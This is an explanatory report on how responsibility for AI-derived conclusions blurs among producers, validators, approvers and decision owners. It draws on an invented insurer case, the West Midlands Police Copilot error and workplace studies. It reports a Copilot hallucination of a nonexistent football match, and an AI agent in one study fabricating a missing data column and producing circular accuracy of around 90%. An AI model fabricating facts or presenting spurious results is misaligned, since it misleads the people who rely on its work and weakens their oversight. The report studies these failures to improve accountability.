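# Who Is Responsible for AI-Derived Conclusions: Junior Staff, Specialists and Supervisors

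## The people and steps between an AI output and a decision

An AI-derived conclusion is a statement, recommendation or piece of work, such as a sales forecast or a summary of case law, that rests on the output of an AI system and that someone may act on. The system is usually a chatbot or an agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision) built on a large language model. In most organisations, one person gets the conclusion from the system, others read or approve it, and eventually someone acts on it, for example by setting a price or turning down an applicant. If the conclusion then proves wrong, it can be hard to say who was responsible for it.

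Using AI at work is now common in the US. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp) reports that in an August 2025 Gallup survey, 45% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, including 10% who used it daily. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp) puts those shares at 52% and 15% in the second quarter of 2026. One in five employees did not know whether their organisation had brought in AI tools. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of US workers used AI for their work at least monthly in the summer of 2026. About a third of those users said their employer had given them formal training.

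Senior staff also use AI. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 51% of leaders, 36% of managers and 26% of employees who manage nobody use it frequently, meaning a few times a week or more. Junior staff are still the clearest case, because they can seldom release work without involving other people.

### Five steps, in an invented case

In this invented example, a junior analyst at an insurance company needs to estimate the flood exposure of 200 houses, meaning the amount the company should expect to pay out for flood damage to them in an average year. The analyst is good with spreadsheets but knows almost nothing about rivers, and gets the estimate from an AI system. The analyst puts it in a short memo and emails that to the underwriting manager, whose department decides which risks the company insures and on what terms. The email is copied to the company's hydrologist, a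 specialist in how water moves over and under land, who does not reply. The manager signs the memo, and a week later the pricing committee uses it to set next year's premiums.

Five steps lie between the analyst's problem and the new premiums: asking the AI a question, getting an output, putting that output into a document, approving the document and acting on it.

The wording of the question determines more than the analyst realises. "Flood" may mean only a river bursting its banks, or it may also include rainwater that the drains cannot carry away. A hydrologist would specify which, but the analyst uses the word without defining it.

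The AI's output is an expected flood loss of £120,000 a year for 200 houses. It assumes that each house has a one-in-a-hundred chance of flooding in any year and that a flood would cause £60,000 of damage, which gives £600 per house. But the one-in-a-hundred chance covers only flooding from rivers. If including rainwater raised the chance to one in fifty, the expected loss would be £1,200 per house, or £240,000 in total. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and only someone who knows about floods would think to question the one-in-a-hundred figure.

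The system may attach links to its sources, which help only if someone opens them. Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, surveyed 25 employees of a large technology company about an AI search tool for personnel questions, and 13 said they never or rarely clicked on the sources in its answers. The sample is tiny, and a personnel question usually carries less risk than a flood estimate, but the result gives no reason to assume that users check answers that come with sources.

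At the third step, the analyst copies £120,000 into the company memo under the heading "Flood exposure". The wording of the question, the assumption about rivers and the figure's provenance all stay in the chat window, so readers of the memo don't see them. Provenance is the record of where the figure came from, including which AI system produced it and which sources anyone checked.

Approval takes the form of a sign-off, which is recorded and lets work leave a team or take effect. The manager finds the memo clear and the total unsurprising, and signs. The mistake starts to cost money only with the action, when the committee sets premiums and the company begins to sell flood cover at half the price it should charge.

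Real work often does not divide neatly into these steps. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes procedures for teams that use AI, based on the idea that a person specifies a task, hands it over, receives an output and checks it. Bara concedes that a growing share of AI use does not fit this pattern. A consultant who develops a strategy over forty turns of dialogue, for example, has no single output for anyone to check. The five steps still occur, but the first three run together, and an approver sees none of those three.

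### Four roles

The producer is the person who obtains the AI output and puts it into a piece of work. The validator is the specialist who tests whether the conclusion is correct in its field. The approver is the supervisor whose sign-off releases the work. The decision owner is the one named person who decides whether to act on the conclusion and answers for the result.

An organisation does not need four people to fill these roles. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) gives the example of a small-business owner who uses AI to review a contract without outside help. That owner produces the reading of the contract, approves it, acts on it and is the only person who validates it. Bara also adapts validation to the size of the group. A person who works alone or in a pair uses a checklist, members of a team of three to seven take turns reviewing one another, and a larger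 department appoints someone to lead validation.

A role can also be unfilled while everyone believes that somebody fills it. At the insurer, the analyst is the producer and the manager is the approver. Nobody validated the flood figure, although the hydrologist's name on the email suggests otherwise. The hydrologist was not asked to test anything and did not do so. There is also no decision owner, because a committee acted and the company never named one of its members to answer for the figure.

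Two sources argue that this last gap matters most. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) recommends that every AI system have a documented human owner, not a committee. Bara wants a named person for every AI output that enters a deliverable or informs a decision, arguing that if only a process is accountable, no one has enough reason to keep the checking up to standard. Under RAND's proposal, the owner of the insurer's AI system would answer for how well the system works in general, and could do that job well without knowing about the 200 houses. Bara's owner would answer for the content of a particular output but would not have to review each one personally, so naming an owner does not by itself provide a validator. Neither source reports a trial of its proposal, and Bara leaves field testing to future research.

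### Responsibility, accountability, authority and liability

In everyday speech, "responsible" can mean at least four things, and arguments about who was responsible for an error often go wrong because people are using the word in different senses.

| Term | Meaning | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for a task | The duty to do a piece of work | The analyst has to deliver the memo by Friday. |
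| Accountability for a result | The duty to answer for how something turns out, including work that other people did | The head of property insurance has to explain to the board why flood cover was too cheap. |
| Authority to decide | The right to commit the organisation | The pricing committee may set premiums; the analyst may not. |
| Legal liability | Exposure to a penalty or a claim for damages | A court orders the company to compensate a customer. |

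One person may hold all four, as the small-business owner does, at least if the business is not a legally separate company. In a larger organisation, different people tend to hold them. The analyst has responsibility but hardly any authority, while the committee has a great deal of authority and may feel little accountability for a number that someone else has already signed off.

RAND argues that when an AI system causes harm, the organisation that deployed it becomes the main target of lawsuits, because courts find it hard to assign fault to an individual who had little control over the system. But an individual can still face criminal charges. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car was involved in a fatal accident after its automated system failed to identify a person with a bicycle and brake. People debated whether Uber, the system's manufacturer or the safety driver was at fault. Five years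 after the accident, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### Who owns the flood estimate?

Suppose a specialist at a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) points out months later that the memo leaves out rainwater. The head of property insurance asks whose estimate it was.

The analyst can blame the hydrologist, who received the memo and raised no objection, or the manager, who signed it. The analyst has no training in hydrology, and the company knew that when it set the task. The hydrologist can blame the analyst, because copying someone on an email is not asking them for a review. The hydrologist is copied on dozens of emails a day, and not replying to one is not a professional opinion on its contents. The manager can also blame the hydrologist. Signing off on a pricing memo confirms that it is complete and fit to go to the committee, and as far as the manager could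 tell, the company's own expert had seen the science. The committee can blame the manager, because it meets to set prices and could not do so if it had to rework every figure in every paper that a department had already approved.

Someone may also say the AI system is responsible. This is the least useful answer because, as Bara observes, an AI system cannot be held accountable in any organisational or legal sense that matters.

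Each of the human answers is plausible, and most are partly true, but "whose estimate was it?" combines several questions. The analyst was responsible for writing the memo, the manager had the authority to release it, and the committee had the authority to act on it. Liability to customers would very probably fall on the company. The head of property insurance still can't find out who was supposed to make sure the estimate was right, because nobody had that job. Organisations end up in this position for several reasons. One remedy is an authority map, a written record of who may produce, validate, approve and act on each kind of conclusion.

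### What AI changes

Managers signed documents they could not check long before language models existed. They were partly protected because a writer's ignorance showed in the work. An analyst who knew no hydrology could not have written a convincing flood estimate and would have had to ask a hydrologist to write one. With an AI system, the analyst can produce a memo that looks much the same without asking the hydrologist.

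Supervisors rely on the appearance of a deliverable to judge the work behind it. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of how workers conceal their use of AI, reports that many workplaces treat an adequate deliverable as evidence that someone has adequately done the work. *greCAPTCHA* (2026) makes a similar point about scientific publishing, where authors can use generative AI to easily produce a polished manuscript they have neither understood nor verified. AI widens an existing gap between the quality of a manuscript and its author's knowledge.

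The largest count of how often people use AI outside their own field comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) randomly sampled more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users in eight occupational groups. They matched each message to an activity in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and compared the result with the sender's stated job. Most messages (61.5%) concerned generic work such as writing emails, 21.8% fell within the sender's occupation, and 16.8% belonged to a different one. Of the messages specific to some occupation, 43.5% were therefore outside the sender's own. In every group outside finance, calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks.

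A salesperson who asks ChatGPT about a balance sheet may only want to follow what the accountant is saying, or may be doing the accountant's work, and the data cannot show which. But some people clearly do take on work outside their expertise. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, a contract and supplies partner described working on a joint proposal in a field where they had "no deep experience or understanding". The partner believed that AI had let them contribute far more than many people with experience in that field. They may have been right, but it is hard to see how someone without that experience could tell.

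In an experiment reported in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at one technology company the same AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The dataset had no column showing who had left, and the instructions warned of this. Without intervention, the agent fabricates the missing column from other columns and then "predicts" it from those same columns. The resulting accuracy is around 90% or more, but it provides no real evidence about who will leave. Eleven of the 20 notebooks participants submitted had this fault.

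Ma and colleagues call the 12 participants with less data-science experience novices. The novices' notebooks were on average 14.6% more complete than those of the eight experts, but the novices understood their notebooks much less well. Only one novice in ten could explain which features the model used, compared with four experts in seven, and no novice noticed the circularity. Two designers handed in fully complete notebooks but scored zero on the questions about what was in them. One of the two held a senior post, so being junior is not the same as lacking expertise in the field. Three of the eight experts, who left everything to the agent, also scored zero.

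Ma and colleagues summarize the contrast as "experts decide, novices approve". If that holds more widely, a supervisor who signs a novice's work may be adding a second approval to a method that no person chose. The sample was small and the time limit tight, and Ma and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test. A better model might also avoid this particular error, although a novice couldn't tell whether it had. Asking the person who produced the work "are you sure?" may not help much. Participants who started with more trust in AI finished more confident in their output (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match), but their notebooks were no better.

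## How one AI error passed through a police force

The flood estimate is a hypothetical example, but West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, made a similar mistake in autumn 2025. A staff member used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to research when the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK. The search produced a match against West Ham United that never took place. Seven weeks later, the match appeared in a police report on the risks of letting Maccabi fans attend a game in Birmingham.

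Anyone could have caught this error by looking up West Ham's results, whereas spotting the error in the flood estimate would have needed a hydrologist. None of the officers who handled the West Ham error caught it.

Aston Villa played Maccabi in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. For large operations, British police appoint a gold commander, who sets the strategy, a silver commander, who turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders, who each run one part of the work, such as intelligence. The police advise on whether away fans may attend but do not make the decision. They give their advice to a safety advisory group, which Birmingham City Council convenes, and the group's advice informs the safety certificate that the council issues.

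### September: from a search to the plan

Guildford (2026), chief constable at the time, described the first steps in a letter to the Home Affairs Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises policing. The force's Intelligence Manager ran the Copilot search on 5 September and emailed the results to the silver commander the same day. The silver commander noted the match in the plan for the operation. On 17 September the Intelligence Manager included it in a briefing to the first gold meeting.

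The Intelligence Manager knew where the match had come from and was best placed to check it. Judging by the job title, the manager was probably neither junior nor working outside their field.

The match would have been easy to check. According to a UK Parliament transcript, John Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told a hearing on 1 December that West Ham were playing the Greek club Olympiacos on the date given for the match. He said Maccabi's last game in the UK had been at Chelsea, and that he had been there. He would have expected someone to ask the Metropolitan Police what had happened at a match in London.

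The force also had a hint that something was wrong. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the transcript of a second hearing on 6 January, an officer had searched the national football policing system for earlier Maccabi games, found nothing relevant and then turned to Google. The empty result meant that the West Ham match needed support from another source, though it did not prove that there had been no match, because the system also held nothing on the games Maccabi had actually played in the UK. Guildford never explained what the Google search had returned.

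The silver commander and the officers at the gold meeting heard about the match second-hand. They could have made the same phone call, but it is unclear whether anyone told them about Copilot. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), evidence from the force suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody initially told Guildford or Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who became gold commander on 17 October. Karen Bradley, the committee's chair, told the Commons that the force had been considering using AI but had not yet authorised it (Hansard, 2026).

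In September the force was still planning to admit Maccabi's fans. O'Hara made this point to MPs who suspected that officers had looked for reasons to ban the fans. The dates support O'Hara on the West Ham match, an error that seems to have begun as a careless answer to a routine question.

### October: two briefings, a letter and a report

The force changed its mind after a video meeting with Dutch police on 1 October and a review of official Dutch reports, both about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the chief inspector who attended it threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. So the force could also no longer show exactly where some of its human intelligence had come from.

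Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, examined what the force then told the advisory group. Andy Cooke is the chief inspector of constabulary, and the document is a letter giving the Home Secretary his preliminary views. He reviewed four of the force's communications with the group:

| Date | What the force supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Spoken briefing by the silver commander | Not materially inaccurate, in Cooke's view |
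| 10 October | Letter from the then gold commander | Inaccurate and unbalanced on Amsterdam; the Home Affairs Committee traces some of the content to an AI search |
| 16 October | Spoken briefing by other officers | Did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies; the group advised the ban at this meeting |
| 24 October | Written report by the silver commander | Included the West Ham match and at least seven other inaccuracies |

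The force's two written accounts were worse than its spoken ones, and it wrote them because the group's chair had asked for a fuller justification. On 9 October the chair requested a slightly clearer rationale, and the force responded with the letter. After the ban had drawn heavy public criticism, the chair asked for a "robust" written report, and the force produced one that included the West Ham match. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the group had given the police an opportunity to harden their evidence to the point of making false claims.

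Cooke writes that the most senior level of the force appears to have approved the report. Whoever approved it may well not have known about Copilot, but they could have found errors without knowing, because the force already had official Dutch reports that contradicted parts of the text. The force wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river", but Dutch police and the official Dutch reports describe one person in a canal, a Maccabi supporter whom members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown in.

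The advisory group was the last to receive the text before the match. If the chief constable did not know about Copilot, the group almost certainly did not either. Its members could still have compared the police account with what was publicly known about Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee criticised them for not doing so, though it accepted that they would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organisation. Cooke is more sympathetic, finding that the police had argued so forcefully that the group had little or no option but to accept a ban.

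### The intelligence commander took no part

On 6 January O'Hara told MPs that the force had taken the unusual precaution of appointing an intelligence bronze commander for this match. This was an intelligence professional whose job was to gather information from every source and help the commanders assess the threat. O'Hara also said that specialists normally assess intelligence, look for corroboration and give it a handling code. At the same hearing Mick Wilkinson, the chief inspector who heads the force's football unit, said that police use the word "intelligence" only for material that has been through some such assessment. They call everything else, including whatever an officer finds online, "information".

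Eight days later, Cooke published his central finding that some of the material in the 24 October report had never passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and that the intelligence bronze commander had not been involved in preparing it. Cooke concluded that, as a result, the force did not properly validate everything it later relied on.

Unlike the insurer, where nobody had the job of validating the flood figure, West Midlands Police had a validator, but the report went out without that person's involvement. The usual route might still not have kept the West Ham match out of the report, because the match had come from the Intelligence Manager. To catch the error, someone other than the person who ran the search would have had to look the match up.

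### How much did AI contribute to the ban?

Bradley told the Commons that the West Ham match was one of the reasons the force gave for banning the fans. The match probably had little influence on the original decision, because the group first advised the ban on 16 October, after two spoken briefings, and was told about the match only in the report for 24 October. The passage that Mann read out to MPs gives only the opponent, the competition and the date, with no information about disorder or how Maccabi fans behave.

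Other AI output may have mattered more. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. The letter of 10 October already contained some AI-derived material. Officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when the group advised the ban on 16 October, but Cooke points out that the gold and silver commanders would have had them in mind when they decided what to recommend.

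The committee does not identify which claims in the letter came from AI. Its examples are that 2,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, that people had been "thrown into the river" and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities. The first may have had a human source, since the force's own records of the Dutch briefing also give a figure of about 2,000.

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the later report and attributes only one, the West Ham match, to AI. The force also wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed over several days. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 only about a different match, in Paris. Guildford called the 5,000 a professional assumption about the whole operation and admitted that nobody had checked it with Amsterdam. Mann thought the claim that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had targeted Muslim communities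 came from combining about 400 Israelis stuck in a casino with a separate group of 50 to 70 fans involved in trouble over a flag and some taxis.

Cooke also found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. He thought it affected both how the force reached its recommendation and how strongly the force argued for it. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part. There was also a real risk, because the force had intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves against the visitors. However, it told the advisory group much more about the danger from Maccabi fans than about the danger to them.

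The ban might well have happened without Copilot. By the time the force wrote its report, it had settled on its recommendation and was collecting material to support it. False statements from both software and people got into the report.

### The denials and the correction

The government had already asked the force to clarify where its intelligence came from, and Guildford replied on 28 November (Jones, 2025, *Policing Minister to CC Craig Guildford*).

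Three days after that reply, an MP asked whether the force had done an AI search and put the result into its report. Guildford answered "No, not at all", as PC Gamer reported, and attributed the West Ham match to a social media search. On 6 January he instead told the committee that an officer had found the match through Google, and said, "We do not use AI." When Bradley asked whether he meant Google's AI function, Guildford said he had been told it was just a Google search. O'Hara also said AI had not been used.

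Guildford had told Cooke's inspectors the same thing, but one of the other people they interviewed at the force said the match came from Copilot. That person called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.

Guildford says he learned of the Copilot search on Friday 9 January. He corrected his evidence in a letter to the committee the following Monday. The JC quotes him as writing that he had "been advised" it was a Google search and had honestly believed it. The committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally. But it understood that someone had disclosed the AI use within the force by 6 January, and it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out before he gave evidence a second time. His explanation had changed between the two hearings, so he had reason to speak to whoever had done the search.

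On 14 January the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had no confidence in Guildford (Hansard, *West Midlands Police Debate*, 2026). He retired later that month. The JC reported that his temporary successor, Scott Green, had suspended use of Copilot and planned training across the force. The suspension was still in place in early March, according to Police Oracle (2026).

### Who answers for it?

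Officials gave different answers about who was responsible. *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police* recounts that Vaz asked Mahmood who was the most senior officer to have reviewed the evidence and signed off the decision. Mahmood replied that the final decision on the police recommendation was the chief constable's. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, had told MPs in November that the advisory group was accountable for the ban. The Home Affairs Committee said the city council was ultimately responsible because it issues the safety certificate.

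These answers are partly compatible, since recommending a ban is different from imposing one. But Foster, another senior person who could have questioned the evidence, had seen the force's material on Amsterdam and raised no concerns about it in his November letter.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) is investigating individuals. On 26 August 2026 it announced that it had notified five people. It named only Guildford. These are allegations, and the IOPC stresses that a notice does not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings. The roles in the table are approximate and are not the IOPC's terms.

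| Person | Closest role | Allegation | Possible level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member who researched and compiled intelligence | Producer of the AI-derived material | Took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing afterwards to help keep it out of briefings | Gross misconduct |
| Senior officer who played a lead role in compiling the briefing of 24 October | Producer of the report | Failed to ensure its accuracy and may have misrepresented some information; the IOPC will also examine the handling of sensitive intelligence | Gross misconduct |
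| Craig Guildford, former chief constable | Approver | May have had oversight of the briefing and failed to ensure due diligence and the highest level of scrutiny | Gross misconduct |
| Senior officer with oversight of the briefing | Approver | Allegations about that oversight, and a lack of balance in references to Maccabi supporters | Misconduct |
| Senior officer who oversaw the operation | Supervisor of the operation as a whole | Insufficient diligence, including over engagement with local Jewish communities, and a lack of impartiality towards Maccabi fans | Misconduct |

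Only the allegation against the staff member mentions AI. The others concern what officers did with the material or how they ran the operation, so they could still stand even if an officer had never heard of the Copilot search. Nobody on the list matches the role of validator, which is consistent with Cooke's finding that the intelligence commander took no part in the report.

The IOPC also says the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the ban, but the advisory group had first advised the ban eight days earlier, so the briefing could only have supported the decision to keep it. The IOPC does not appear to have announced an outcome for any of the five by early December 2026.

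## Why ownership of an AI conclusion becomes unclear

The insurer's flood figure and the police force's West Ham match both passed through several hands, and each person could assume that someone else was responsible for the claim. Five causes contribute to this: people lose track of where the claim came from, its producer cannot judge its content, control over the decision shifts away from the person entitled to make it, several people share the chance to check, and the producer has reasons not to mention AI. An organisation can fix one of these and still have the other four.

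### Lost provenance

The flood figure lost its context when the analyst copied it into the memo, and such context is hard to recover. Someone who doubts an estimate that a colleague worked out can ask how they reached it. If the estimate came from a chatbot, the colleague may remember the question but cannot reconstruct the reasoning, and asking the chatbot again may produce a different number.

The answer in the report may also be the third or fourth that the user saw. In the survey by Ali and colleagues, 19 of the 25 employees said they would rephrase the question if the AI search tool gave a poor answer. Rephrasing is sensible if the user can recognise a poor answer, but a user who knows little about the subject may keep rephrasing until an answer looks right. Readers will see only the last answer.

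The Kenyan and Nigerian workers in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* said that drafting was rarely the hard part of using AI. The harder part was release work, the paper's term for making a draft defensible before a client sees it. They checked drafts against the standards of their field, looked for real sources when the AI's references failed, and refused to delegate some tasks. But these were small businesses, where the person using the AI often also answers to the client. In a larger organisation, the person who produces a draft may leave release work to the approver, who may assume that the producer has already done it.

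Without a record of where each statement came from, an approver also can't tell which ones need a specialist. If three figures in a twenty-page report came from an AI system and nobody marked them, the approver has to check everything or guess. A missing record also makes errors harder to explain afterward. West Midlands Police gave MPs two wrong explanations of where its fictitious football match had come from before it gave the right one.

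### Producers who cannot judge the content

Marking the three figures would help only if someone could assess them, and the producer often can't. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of what happens when people use AI to do another occupation's work. The experiment took place at IG Group, a British financial trading company whose web analysts write investing articles for its website. As Rand (2026) describes it in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, the 78 participants were 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists. Each person outlined an article and then wrote it. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, a generative AI tool built for the company, and graded the results out of 5.

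| Group | Average grade for the outline, with AI | Average grade for the article, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, web analysts, marketers and technologists wrote outlines of about the same quality. The marketers' articles were also almost as good as the web analysts', but the technologists' were not. *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts*, excerpted on bobmorris.biz, reports that the technologists' writing grades were essentially the same with and without AI. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point where AI stops closing the gap the "GenAI wall". AI saved all three groups time, cutting the average for writing from 87 minutes to 22.

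Interviews after the experiment, reported in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), suggest that the technologists gained so little because they often made the AI's drafts worse. They treated the article like technical documentation, so they cut passages that sounded like marketing, removed the lines inviting readers to act, and shortened the text below the length that helps a page rank in search results. One data scientist admitted having "added random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing. A supervisor who saw those edits might well have assumed that the data scientist had reviewed the draft and stood behind it.

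The experiment is limited evidence about ownership. The researchers graded articles for clarity and competent writing, so the results don't show whether the technologists let through more false statements about investing. The groups were small, especially once divided into people with and without AI. The experiment also dates from 2024, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves. A better system might write an article that a technologist should leave unedited, but the technologist would still have to recognize that it needed no changes.

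Novices can also use AI to learn. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people comparable to early-career knowledge workers to study a technical field on their own with either traditional resources or a language model. On average, the language model group performed significantly better on the task. A junior employee who has a week to study flood risk with an AI tutor is in a better position than one who needs a flood risk estimate by Friday.

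Some organisations make the problem harder to see by treating junior staff as their AI experts. MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* summarises a study by Kellogg and colleagues, who interviewed 78 junior consultants in July and August 2023. The consultants had one or two years' experience and had just used GPT-4, then a leading model, on a business problem for a fictional clothing retailer. The researchers asked them what difficulties AI might cause with their managers and how to resolve those difficulties. The consultants misjudged what the system could do, proposed changing people's routines rather than the system's design, and thought about single projects where experts would have thought about the whole company. For example, they suggested training users to validate AI output, whereas experts preferred a system that links to its sources.

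The study points to a risk that managers rely on juniors to know when the AI can be trusted, while juniors rely on managers to notice if the content is wrong. Hila Lifshitz-Assaf, one of the researchers, thinks that leaders are "over-trusting the juniors" and remain accountable whatever the juniors tell them. Training people to check is still reasonable advice, and the interviews record what consultants said they would recommend, not what they did.

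Many junior staff say they are more careful than this. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior software developers in Brazil. Whether they could check the result mattered more to their decisions about using AI than deadlines or difficulty. They gave AI routine code, page layouts and automated tests, and tended to keep decisions about system architecture and business rules for themselves. One said she used AI only for things she already knew how to do, because otherwise she could not judge the output. If all producers behaved like this, the second cause would largely disappear.

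Two of the 13 described breaking the rule. One used AI to add Google Maps to a product without understanding how the integration worked, asked a colleague to review it and still felt uneasy. The other let AI write a business rule for a financial project without fully understanding it. The client found an error, and the team had to roll back operations. This developer was one of three working to deadlines that were already based on using AI, so the choice may not have been entirely free.

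The developers' descriptions of themselves may also be unreliable. Nearly all said that AI makes people dependent, but nearly all denied that it had happened to them. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, watched ten junior engineers in the US debug an unfamiliar application with an AI agent, and interviewed ten senior engineers. They found that on unfamiliar work juniors often relied on the agent too much, or corrected its mistakes with little intuition to guide them. The two studies are compatible, because a developer who can choose may avoid AI on work they can't check, while Feng and colleagues' participants had to do the task they were given, as employees usually do. Feng and colleagues also found that company policies constrained how engineers divided control with AI more than personal preference did.

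Software is also a favourable case because a developer can run the code to see whether it works, whereas the insurance analyst can't test a conclusion about flooding that way.

### Real authority moves away from formal authority

A company might require a signature because the producer knows little, but that signature can lose its force without anyone breaking a rule. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how this happens by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A superior who knows less than a subordinate may keep formal authority but lose real authority.

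In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or none. At the start the projects all look alike, and for each person at least one would be bad enough to rule out choosing blindly. Both investigate. The superior learns exactly what every project would yield with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate does so with probability *e*. Raising either probability takes effort. There are three possible outcomes:

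- With probability *E*, the superior knows the answer and picks the project that is best for the superior, whatever the subordinate prefers.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the subordinate knows. The subordinate proposes a favourite project and the superior rubber-stamps it.
- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither knows, and nothing happens.

Rubber-stamping is rational here because the superior expects the subordinate's preferred option to yield a fraction α of the best possible profit, which is better than doing nothing or picking at random.

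This report applies Aghion and Tirole's model to AI, which they were not writing about, and uses its own hypothetical numbers. Suppose that before AI, a manager understood 60% of the questions and an analyst understood 50%. With AI, the analyst can offer an answer to 95% of them, while the manager has far more documents to read and understands only 30%.

| | Before AI (*E* = 0.6, *e* = 0.5) | With AI (*E* = 0.3, *e* = 0.95) |
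|---|---|---|
| Manager really decides | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Manager rubber-stamps | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 |
| Nothing happens | 0.20 | 0.035 |

The manager signs in both columns, with the same title and formal authority, but the analyst's share of real authority has more than tripled.

There are two reasons to expect *E* to fall. One is overload, because a manager who supervises more work has less time for each piece. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) predicts from a theoretical model that each manager will gradually supervise more people as AI raises productivity, though it also predicts that firms will employ fewer and more knowledgeable workers. The other reason, from Aghion and Tirole, is urgency. They note that outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually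 have to accept it.

The other reason is that checking seems less useful when the subordinate appears to know the answer. In the model, a superior keeps investigating until the burden of extra effort equals the extra gain, which is (1 − α*e*)*B*, where *B* is the profit from the best project. If *B* is 100 and α is 0.8, the gain is 60 when *e* is 0.5 and only 24 when *e* is 0.95. A manager who believes the analyst is nearly always right will rationally check less.

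These changes don't have to hurt the company. With the same values, and leaving out the cost of effort, the manager's expected profit rises from 76 before AI (60 from the manager's own choices and 16 from the analyst's) to 83.2 afterwards. Aghion and Tirole stress that giving up control can be beneficial, partly because subordinates take more initiative when they expect less interference.

But that result depends on the subordinate knowing the answer. Aghion and Tirole assume that a subordinate who learns nothing would rather admit it than recommend a project. Someone with a chatbot may be in neither position, because the chatbot can supply a plausible answer that its user cannot judge. *The Appearance of Knowing* (2026), an essay in a management journal, argues that AI makes it easy to produce "the appearance of knowledge", in the form of plausible claims that circulate as if someone had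 justified them.

Suppose the analyst understands only half of the questions and, for another 45%, has an AI answer that merely looks right. The manager approves answers without checking them as often as before, in 66.5% of all cases. This 66.5% is made up of 35% where the analyst knows the answer and 31.5% where neither of them does. Before AI, when neither of them knew, the analyst would have said so.

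The company may still benefit. In this example, the unjudged AI answers would have to yield an average of about 57 out of 100 for the manager to do as well as before, and a good system might achieve that. But even if most of the answers are right, ownership is unclear because the manager approves them on the basis that the analyst seems to know, the analyst passes on what the AI produced, and neither could explain why the answer is correct. The manager's incentive to check is also too weak. If the extra answers were worthless, the gain from checking would still be 60, but the manager would act as if it were 24.

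Specialists can also lose real authority through the way they present AI predictions. *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous* (Leonardi and Leavell, 2026) compared two urban planning organisations in the western US that used the same simulation software, which draws on machine learning to predict how a region will develop over 20 years. The study drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026). Planners at one organisation showed the public detailed 3D scenes and spoke of what "will happen". Their audiences came to treat the prediction as reality and no longer saw a need for the planners. Planners at the other organisation used plainer, less detailed charts and kept the software subordinate to their own judgement, and people continued to consult them.

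The case suggests that a specialist may lose influence because an output looks finished, even when the specialist is in the room. However, the two organisations may differ in many ways besides their graphics, and this software is not a chatbot.

### Several people who could have checked

Responsibility is even harder to assign when several people approve a conclusion. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). Because many officials contribute to a government decision in many ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it.

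Thompson rejects two common answers about who is responsible. The first holds the person highest in the chain of command responsible. This is simple, but it blames superiors for things they could not have controlled and excuses their subordinates. The second holds everyone in the group responsible, which fails to distinguish those who caused the harm from those who tried to prevent it. Thompson instead asks what each person contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is not always an excuse, because people can be at fault for not finding out.

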